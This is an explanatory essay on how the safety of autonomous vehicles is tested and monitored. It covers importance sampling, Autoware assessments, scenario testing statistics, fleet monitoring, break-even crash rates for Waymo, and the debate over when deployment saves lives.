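Importance sampling estimates how often rare crashes happen by making dangerous events more common in simulation, then correcting for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one of every 100,000 simulated trips, and the car crashes in a fifth of those cases. Its crash rate is then 2 per million trips, and 10,000 ordinary trips would almost certainly pass without a crash. Engineers can instead make a driver cut in on one of every 10 simulated trips. In 10,000 trips, the car then meets about 1,000 cut-ins and crashes about 200 times. Because cut-ins are 10,000 times as common as normal, the engineers count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The 200 crashes then count as 0.02 crashes in 10,000 trips, or 2 per million, which matches the original rate.

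In general, a crash on simulated trip x gets the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that trip in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test. A trip consists of many small decisions by other drivers, so the weight is a product of such ratios, one for each moment. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of trips.

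Reweighting old road data uses the same kind of ratio, but the analyst has to accept whatever crashes happened and may have to count one of them a hundred times. In a simulator, engineers choose which events to make common, so they can collect hundreds of crashes with tiny weights, and the estimate depends much less on luck.

With dozens of vehicles moving at once, it is hard to choose what dangerous action a nearby vehicle should take and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make these choices. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards, and set the reward higher when the resulting estimate of the crash rate had less variance.

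To get around the curse of rarity, Feng and colleagues deleted the harmless moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". In a preliminary exercise, they trained a network only to make the test car crash. Deleting the harmless moments removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the rest learned the task, but an otherwise identical network trained on all the data did not.

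In simulated 400-meter drives along a two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in 310 drives under the full method, compared with once in 6.3 million in normal traffic. Each crash therefore counted, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, or about 23,000 miles instead of 47 million. Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. These tests reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

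They call these estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result from their simulated normal traffic. Whether they also equal the result on a real road depends on two assumptions:

- The test must sometimes produce every course of events that could lead to a crash. If no simulated driver ever reverses down a ramp, the crashes this would cause are missing from the estimate, and no weight can restore them.
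- The simulated traffic must have the right frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are really three times as common as P(x) implies, the estimated rate of such crashes is three times too low. Running more simulations would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They mention weather only as a possible extension, so their crash rates don't cover snow or floods. An operator moving to a snowy city would have to measure how often each kind of snow occurs and simulate how it affects cameras and tires.

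The network itself can also introduce errors. In one variant, it gathered training data using the same behavior that the training was meant to improve. It caused crashes more and more often during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by keeping the data-gathering behavior fixed.

### The October 2026 assessment

Several of the same researchers, working with others, have since built a fuller test around this idea. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which outsiders can give a car without access to its software. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Autoware, a free, open-source driving system.

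One half resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic, with 33 to 99 cases for each. It excludes cases that are trivially easy or in which nobody could avoid a collision. Each case is run three times, and a single collision in any run means the system fails that skill.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It avoided pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 150 runs, but hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of runs. An average rate of pedestrian collisions would therefore depend almost entirely on what share of pedestrians used a crosswalk, and could change greatly in a city where people cross differently.

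The other half uses importance sampling to estimate an overall crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of a test facility with roundabouts, traffic lights and a main road. Its estimated rate was one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The laps also exposed faults nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a way around it and then got stuck. Its developers fixed that fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because it did not account for a crossing car's red light and predicted that the car would keep going.

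These results are good evidence that the test finds faults, but they provide little evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system. They also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so it couldn't make perception errors, and they tested it only for daytime driving in dry weather at up to 30 mph. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) already included the simulated laps, so some of the work is older than its date suggests. The researchers tested one commercial system, a Tesla, on two skills. It passed all ten cases, but even if the cases were chosen at random, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

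Liu and colleagues made simulated drivers err by occasionally ignoring a vehicle next to them, then adjusted how often different errors occurred until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This close match is limited evidence that the simulated traffic was realistic, because the researchers had tuned the simulation to real crash data. It also covers only traffic among human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

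Liu and colleagues argue that testers should examine ordinary skills as well as rare cases. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. But that percentage doesn't measure the risk per mile. If unusual conditions made up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, the crash rate per mile would be 11 times as high in them as in ordinary conditions.

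Researchers have also recently tried to make simulated dangerous situations more realistic, or to train cars on them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the simulated scene and uses them to guide the surrounding traffic. This should make the simulated drivers' mistakes more like people's, but CrashSim can only draw on kinds of crashes that someone has recorded.

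In *CriticalScenes* (2026), researchers generated dangerous scenes, trained driving models on them and tested the models in a different simulator. One model's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while another's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The first model also became worse at reproducing the paths of recorded drivers, which is a common measure of driving models, so a developer who judged it by that measure would have concluded that the training had failed.

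### Which tests find the faults that matter?

In most scenario testing, engineers divide driving into categories, such as merging or turning left, test some cases in each, and fix what goes wrong. They don't try to estimate a crash rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that covering every category doesn't measure the remaining risk. That risk also depends on each category's share of driving, which new roads and roadworks keep changing.

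Zhao and colleagues also compared the two approaches as ways of finding faults, and proved that neither always wins. Suppose a car has one fault, which appears in 2% of the cases in a single category. Engineers can afford 10,000 tests. They can run 100 in each of 100 categories, or let the car meet 10,000 situations at random in normal traffic. The chances of finding the fault follow from the formulas in the paper:

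| The faulty category's share of driving | Chance that category tests find the fault | Chance that random driving finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | 18% |
| 1% | 87% | 86% |
| 10% | 87% | nearly 100% |

Category tests do better when the faulty category makes up less than one hundredth of driving, because it makes up one hundredth of the tests. They are therefore valuable before a change in conditions, since a category that is rare today may be common in the next city. But a missed fault causes more failures when its category is common. In the bottom row, the fault causes a failure in one of every 500 situations, a hundred times as many as in the top row, and category tests would miss it 13% of the time. A developer therefore has reason to use both.

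Scenario tests usually happen in simulators, so Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. Engineers run comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator, and require the two failure rates to agree within a set margin at a set level of confidence. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Confidence that the rates agree to within 2 percentage points is about 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises that confidence to 91%. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it, which raises its near-miss rate to 2.9%.

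The check works for near misses because they are fairly common. Crashes are so rare that 500 road scenarios would probably include none. A simulator that also produced none would match the road results perfectly, even if it left out every cause of real crashes. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing quite different failures. They consider a failure that happens only in simulation tolerable, but a real hazard missing from the simulator could be catastrophic. Their measure treats both kinds of error alike, so it would need changing before a regulator could rely on it.

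### Safeguards while the car is driving

No set of tests will include every situation, so a car also needs some protection in the untested ones. One common design has a main system that proposes what to do, a separate checker that can reject the proposal, and a fallback that brings the car to a safe state. The checker may look for danger in the planned path or for signs that the scene is unfamiliar.

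Detecting unfamiliar scenes is difficult because nearly every street scene is new in its exact geometry, but few of the differences affect driving. Xu and colleagues found rare and challenging scenes in about 0.03% of Waymo's logged miles. A hypothetical fleet drives 4 million miles a week, about twice Waymo's weekly mileage in late 2025. Its detector makes one decision per mile, catches 99% of the challenging miles and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each week it would raise about 1,200 correct alarms and 40,000 false ones. If the cars stopped for every alarm, they would block traffic and risk rear-end collisions. Engineers could reduce the false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more real dangers.

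Even measuring how well such a detector works is hard. If it makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

In their August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when a log counts a checker's errors without recording whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. They used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, and assumed an assessor who is 90% confident that the checker makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. The missing detail has no effect while the checker has made no errors, but has a very large effect once it has made one.

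Suppose a checker makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores error types would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who considers error types, and believes that even a good checker occasionally makes each type, would need about 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many. If the assessor considers error types but doesn't hold that belief, confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because for all the assessor knows, a good checker would never make this type of error, and a single one could mean that the checker is bad.

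This mathematical result concerns worst cases, and Salako and Muhammad haven't linked it to crash rates. It does show that an assessor can be too optimistic even when using a method designed for caution. When the types are unknown, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Recording the types would be better, and would also let an operator see whether a new city had brought more missed dangers or only more needless stops.

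A company can instead narrow the operational design domain to keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly. This works well when staff know about the conditions in advance, as with a closed road or a forecast blizzard, but less well for a flash flood or a lane that workers closed ten minutes ago. In those cases the car itself has to detect that it has left its domain, so the detection problem remains.

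Help from remote staff can fail at four points:

- The car must realize that it needs help. If it mistakes a construction zone for an open lane, it may never ask.
- The request must reach a person in time. In the San Francisco blackout, a backlog of requests left cars waiting in the road.
- That person must understand the scene, perhaps through cameras that can't see around a truck, and give the right answer.
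- The car must carry out the answer safely, even if the scene has changed in the meantime.

If each step worked 99% of the time, all four would work about 96% of the time. The steps are also more likely to fail together in an emergency, when many cars need the same staff and phone network.

### How fast does monitoring notice a change?

When these safeguards fall short, the operator has to notice the problem from what happens on the road. At 4 million miles a week and Waymo's current rate of 0.67 per million miles, a fleet would have about 2.7 injury crashes a week. In three and a half weeks, it would normally have about 9, and it would have 15 or more by chance less than 5% of the time. If a change doubled the crash rate, it would have 15 or more about 80% of the time. An operator that treats 15 as an alarm would therefore probably notice the change within a month. If it repeated the test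 every three and a half weeks, it would also get a false alarm about once every year and a half.

Crashes with a serious injury or death are much rarer. At 0.01 per million miles, the fleet would have one every 25 weeks. The table shows how long the same kind of test would have to run for an 80% chance of detecting a change.

| Increase in the crash rate | Injury crashes (2.7 a week) | Airbag crashes (1.2 a week) | Serious-injury crashes (one every 25 weeks) |
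|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | over 80 years |
| 50% | 11 weeks | 6 months | 15 years |
| Doubling | 3 to 4 weeks | 8 weeks | over 4 years |
| Tenfold | 1 day | 2 days | 8 weeks |

In practice it would take longer. The table assumes that crashes are independent, that the operator knows the normal rate exactly, and that it learns of every crash and its severity immediately.

The change may also affect only some of the driving. If the injury rate doubles on 10% of miles, say in one city or at night, the overall rate rises by only 10%, and the test would take more than four and a half years to detect it. Tracking those miles separately would cut this to about eight months. But an operator that tracked 20 categories separately would get about 20 times as many false alarms, so it would have to choose the categories carefully or set a stricter threshold.

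Near misses can reveal a change in safety sooner than crashes can. One way to measure them is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. In Autoware's crosswalk test, the car never hit a pedestrian, but in 6 of the 150 runs it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the person had cleared it. If a fleet had 100 near misses for every injury crash, a 10% increase in near misses could be detected in about two and a half weeks.

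Counting near misses helps only if near misses and injuries rise together. Liu and colleagues note that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can lead to rear-end crashes, so a cautious update could reduce near misses with pedestrians and still cause more rear-end crashes. A rare fault that is usually fatal might produce no near misses. An operator therefore needs to check which kinds of near misses came before its past crashes.

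Traffic violations can reveal a danger even when nobody is hurt. The school-bus violations and the closed-lane incidents came to light without a reported injury. But violations are counted only if someone notices them. A car that fails to recognize a closed lane may not record that it entered one, so reports from police, road workers and school districts are a valuable check on the company's logs.

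A single incident can also be enough to reveal a problem if investigators find its cause, as they did after the San Antonio flood. The waiting times in the table therefore apply to changes that nobody can trace to a specific fault, such as when a new release judges gaps in traffic slightly less well than the previous one.

### Expanding in stages and withdrawing in parts

The same calculation applies to the staged expansion that Bishop and colleagues propose. Suppose an operator installs a new release on a tenth of its cars, and the release doubles their injury rate. Detecting the increase takes as many miles as it would if the whole fleet had the release, so it takes about eight months instead of less than one. The fleet has about nine extra injury crashes before detection in either case.

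Releasing software in stages helps more with severe faults. If a release made injury crashes ten times as common and the operator took two weeks to find and remove the cause, a full rollout would lead to about 48 extra injury crashes. Installing it on a tenth of the cars would limit this to about 5. Fewer cars would also share the fault if a blackout or flood occurred, and the operator could compare them with cars running the old software on the same streets in the same weather.

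A safety case can bring all this evidence together. UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, provides methods for assessing the safety case for a whole automated vehicle. Salako and Muhammad suggest using statistical results to support individual claims within such a case, and updating them as more evidence comes in. They warn that their results hold only between major software updates or changes in the driving environment.

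Breaking the safety argument into separate claims can expose failures that a crash rate would miss. Suppose a company claims that its cars won't enter closed freeway lanes. A single car driving between the cones refutes that claim, even though the injury rate doesn't change. The company then knows which part of its argument has failed and where its cars should stop driving until it has better evidence. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, because companies publish little about how they test.

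Regulators can respond in a similarly limited way. California's rules of April 2026 allow targeted restrictions on an operator. Waymo lost only its freeway access in November 2026, whereas Cruise had lost all its driverless permits. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may wait for injuries before it acts. A regulator that can impose a narrower restriction can act after a handful of violations, and it disrupts the service much less if they turn out to have been bad luck.

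## How bad would new conditions have to be to cancel the safety gain?

Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes and flood water and passed stopped school buses, yet their injury-crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark. A system with such a large advantage can do badly in some conditions and still crash less often than people overall. This is the best reply to the worry that a past safety record won't hold when conditions change, and a short calculation shows its limits.

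### How much worse could the cars get?

Suppose a share q of a fleet's miles moves into new conditions, where it has x injury crashes per million miles. On the remaining miles it keeps Waymo's rate of 0.67. Its overall rate only equals the human benchmark of 3.77 when

(1 − q) × 0.67 + q x = 3.77

Solving for x gives the break-even rate in the new conditions:

| Share of miles in new conditions (q) | Break-even injury crashes per million miles (x) | Multiple of the human benchmark |
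|---|---|---|
| 1% | 311 | 82 |
| 10% | 32 | 8 |
| 25% | 13 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3.8 | 1 |

At 311 injury crashes per million miles, a car would have one about every 3,200 miles. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would have about three a year. An operator seems very unlikely to keep sending its cars out in conditions they handled that badly.

In the tests of research models described earlier, artificial snow multiplied the rate of planned collisions by up to 6.3. If snow multiplied Waymo's injury rate by 6.3 and a tenth of its miles were in snow, its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.0. Those tests are weak evidence about Waymo's cars, but the effect of snow would have to be several times larger to cancel Waymo's advantage.

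The harm that conditions already in the record can cause is even more limited. If a hazard was present on 1% of Waymo's past miles, the injury-crash rate on those miles can't have been much above the 67 per million miles calculated earlier. Such a hazard would have to grow from 1% to at least 5.6% of miles to cancel the fleet's whole safety advantage.

The operator should also notice quickly. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet whose crash rate rose to the benchmark would go from about 2.7 injury crashes a week to 15. The kind of alarm described in the previous section would have about an 80% chance of detecting this within two days, if reports arrived immediately. The fleet would no longer be preventing crashes, but this wouldn't cancel its earlier safety gain, which Waymo puts at 841 injury crashes avoided.

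The basic result holds with Los Angeles's rates, though the safety advantage there is smaller and so is the margin. The break-even rate at q = 10% is about 17 per million, or 7 times the local benchmark. Leaving out the correction for unreported injuries lowers the overall benchmark to 2.56 and the break-even rate to about 20, but the basic result still holds.

### People also do worse in hard conditions

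These figures hold the human rate fixed at 3.77. If human drivers crash k times as often in the new conditions as in the old ones, the break-even rate becomes

x = 3.77k + 3.10 × (1 − q) / q

When q is small, k has little effect on the break-even rate. If people crash twice as often in the new conditions (k = 2), the break-even rate at q = 10% rises only from 32 to 35. But if a fleet does all its driving in the new conditions (q = 100%), the break-even rate is 3.77k, which depends only on the human crash rate there.

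Human drivers' crash and death rates vary a lot. In San Francisco, drivers crash about twice as often per mile between 3 AM and 6 AM as between 6 AM and 9 AM. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that in Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Road design explains some of the difference between roads, and tiredness and drinking probably explain some of the difference at night, so neither figure measures only how people cope with unfamiliar conditions.

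New drivers come closer, because nearly every situation is unfamiliar to them. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that drivers under about 25 are riskier than older ones, although youth itself may account for part of this. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Its roads could be much more dangerous than today's, even if engineers could find no specific fault to fix. We accept young drivers partly because they are a small share of traffic and most improve within a few years, whereas a fleet that drove like them would be a large share of traffic and might not improve.

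Snow is harder to judge because Waymo's human benchmark doesn't include it and so can't provide a value of k for a snowy city. People almost certainly drive worse in snow, but a company can't rule out a larger drop in its cars' performance.

Koopman also points to an error in the opposite direction, which is that the average human record includes driving in dangerous weather, when a robotaxi may stay parked. Waymo's cars were already avoiding heavy rain and fog in 2024, so some of their safety advantage may come from not driving in the worst weather. This effect is probably small in the five cities Waymo measures, where severe weather is uncommon, but it could be larger in a city with long winters.

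### One failure in many cars

The break-even calculation treats the extra crashes as spread over many miles, which would give the operator time to react. But a common-cause failure could produce them in an afternoon. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it.

Waymo's cars have had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts. One shared failure that caused 55 such crashes would cancel that gain. If each crash involved a different car, those cars would equal about 1.2% of the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's freeway recall of November 2026.

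This example illustrates scale and is not a forecast. None of Waymo's known shared failures has come close to that scale. In the San Francisco blackout, the stalled cars were not moving. The largest single-day group of closed-lane incidents in the spring involved seven cars and no reported collision.

The 1.2% figure also depends on every crash in the cluster being serious, but only about 6% of injury crashes in the human benchmark are. At that rate, 55 serious crashes would mean nearly 1,000 injury crashes in total, involving 22% of the vehicles. The share could be much closer to 1.2% for a fault that appeared at freeway speed than for one that appeared in slow city traffic.

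At 4 million miles a week, a fleet with Waymo's record avoids about 0.8 serious crashes a week, so it would take about 16 months to make up for the 55. A fleet ten times as large would take just as long if the fault hit the same share of cars, because it would avoid ten times as many serious crashes each week but also have ten times as many cars fail. A shared failure on this scale every few years would therefore reduce the safety gain without cancelling it, while one a year would more than cancel it.

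Nobody has established a comparable margin for deaths. Koopman writes that no company has enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about fatalities. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts accepts this but argues that any rare situation in which a Waymo would kill someone should also have caused a larger number of milder crashes, which would probably have shown up by now.

It is reasonable to expect mild crashes to reveal a deadly fault if the fault occurs often. If a fault caused ten injury crashes for every death, and it killed people at the national rate for human drivers, it would have caused roughly 30 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, enough for investigators to see a pattern. But mild crashes can't reveal a shared failure that hasn't happened yet, because it hasn't caused any.

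### What does waiting cost?

Caution costs lives too if the cars are safer than the people who would otherwise drive. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 futures they examined:

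| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035. Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, mainly because people keep driving themselves for longer. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined, and in most, it also saved more in the short term. They found that waiting could save about as many lives only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

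These results depend on assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users enter the pace of safety improvement and the model doesn't predict it. The early scenario assumes that cars learn by driving more miles in more places and kinds of weather. Changing conditions could interrupt that learning or undo some of it.

A temporary setback wouldn't overturn the result. Suppose automated cars drove a fifth of US miles and were 50% deadlier than human drivers. With about 40,000 road deaths a year in total, they would add roughly 4,000 deaths a year. That would be a disaster, but it would have to continue for 130 years to cancel a difference of 520,000 lives.

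A lasting plateau is a more serious problem. If the cars never got beyond 10% safer, they would save only about 3,200 lives a year even when they drove 80% of all miles. Over fifty years, that comes to 160,000 lives, far fewer than the late scenario would save. But the late scenario depends on developers making the cars nearly perfect without much driving on public roads. If the cars stalled at 10% under either policy, waiting would save no more lives. The comparison therefore depends less on whether the cars improve smoothly than on whether they need widespread use to improve.

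Waymo's cumulative reduction in injury crashes is the same as it was 100 million miles ago, so its record shows a steady advantage more than an improving one. The fleet was expanding during that time, so better software may have offset harder driving, or neither the software nor the difficulty of the driving may have changed much.

The thin margin in the 10% policy is another reason for doubt. A car that is 10% safer than people loses its advantage if its crash rate roughly doubles on a tenth of its miles. Waymo's injury rate would have to rise to about 47 times its usual level on the same share of miles to reach the human benchmark. Waymo could therefore stay safer than human drivers through a hard winter or a bad software release that would make a barely better system more dangerous than they are.

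Kalra did not recommend deployment at the first sign of an advantage. She told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life over time, so the right threshold was probably between slightly better and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the same conclusion, a "middle ground", from the report. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said this did not influence the work.

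Strigini also raises the ethics of shifting risk between current and future road users. If self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, both groups gain on average. If a company releases a system that is worse in some new condition so that it can learn, current road users bear the risk and future ones get most of the benefit.

For a service like Waymo's, the harm from delay is easier to estimate than it was in 2017. Stopping a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week if people drove all those miles instead. That is a strong reason not to halt service on streets where the cars have a good record. The estimate is much less useful for freeways or snow, where a delay might increase or reduce deaths, because no published comparison shows how many crashes the cars would prevent there.

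### Is average harm the right test?

The analysis so far counts all injury crashes equally. Koopman thinks that a self-driving system must be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but that this is not enough. He imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would or should accept this outcome.

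In his other, less extreme example, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Based on the 7,522 pedestrians killed in 2022, that would mean about 22,600 deaths a year, still well below today's total for all traffic deaths. The safety gain would go only to people who could afford the rides, while pedestrians would be in more danger.

Waymo's injury data show no such transfer of risk to pedestrians in general, since its pedestrian injury crashes are 93% below the benchmark. But the data don't separate out children or road workers, who were put at risk in the school-bus and closed-lane incidents. Koopman and Widen also suggest that incidents may be concentrated in certain neighborhoods. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the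 busiest areas for emergency calls, so the number may reflect how often fire crews and robotaxis meet there. Without a rate per call, the figure is a reason to investigate but not good evidence that the risk is higher there.

An average safety gain can also come from the car's other features rather than its driving software. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that is 10% safer than human drivers only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, while the driving software makes the same cars more dangerous. They call this a risk subsidy. It seems unlikely to explain much of Waymo's advantage, because the Swiss Re study found that Waymo's reductions in claims were almost as large when the comparison was limited to drivers of newer cars.

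Cheap robotaxis could also lead people to travel more by car or give up public transport, which is safer. Koopman would therefore count deaths per person as well as per mile. If a car were 10% safer per mile, 11% more driving would cancel the benefit. At Waymo's injury rate, driving would have to increase more than fivefold. One reader replied to Koopman that a count of deaths leaves out the value of trips people couldn't otherwise make.

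Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements instead of a single weighted score. A system should do no worse on average, drive defensively, obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to, have no unresolved safety defects, and put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk. Doing well on one requirement would not make up for failing another. If a system met them all, he would see no reason to hold it back until it was perfect.

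*Safety First, Always*, by Families for Safe Streets, would allow full commercial deployment only if automated vehicles cut death, injury and crash rates at least tenfold on average, without increasing those rates in any single approved operating domain. The group's founders had loved ones killed or seriously injured in traffic. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group argues that requiring automated vehicles only to match human drivers is like requiring a seat belt only to work as well as no seat belt.

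The safety requirement for each domain matters most when conditions change, because a system that is at least as safe as people in every situation will be at least as safe in any mix of those situations. It would still need new evidence for situations outside its approved domains.

Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, says in *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026) that Waymo has already reached the tenfold level. That is true of serious injuries, which are down 95%, but injury crashes overall are down 82%, which is less than a sixfold reduction. Miller thinks the bigger difficulty is applying the rule to single domains, because deaths are too rare. By the statistical rule of three, each domain would need about 275 million miles without a death. He suggests judging domains by injuries, claims and traffic violations instead. If a fleet had Waymo's average advantage in a domain,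 about 1.7 million miles would usually be enough to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

People who favor faster deployment object that every added requirement also harms people. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* notes that crashes kill well over a million people a year worldwide and argues that technology like Waymo's could virtually eliminate road deaths and injuries. That claim goes well beyond an 82% reduction on surface streets in five US areas. But the basic objection is sound, because human drivers also hit pedestrians and children while regulators wait. A rule meant to protect one group would leave that group worse off if it delayed a car that was safer for everyone.

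Koopman replies that a company can often fix a dangerous pattern without giving up the safety benefit. He accepts that meeting the other requirements first might save somewhat fewer lives at the start. Supporters of faster deployment can answer that this loss should be estimated, and it will differ from case to case. Keeping Waymo's cars away from school buses that are loading would reduce their driving very little, whereas keeping them out of a whole city until they had been shown to be safe in every domain could reduce it a great deal.
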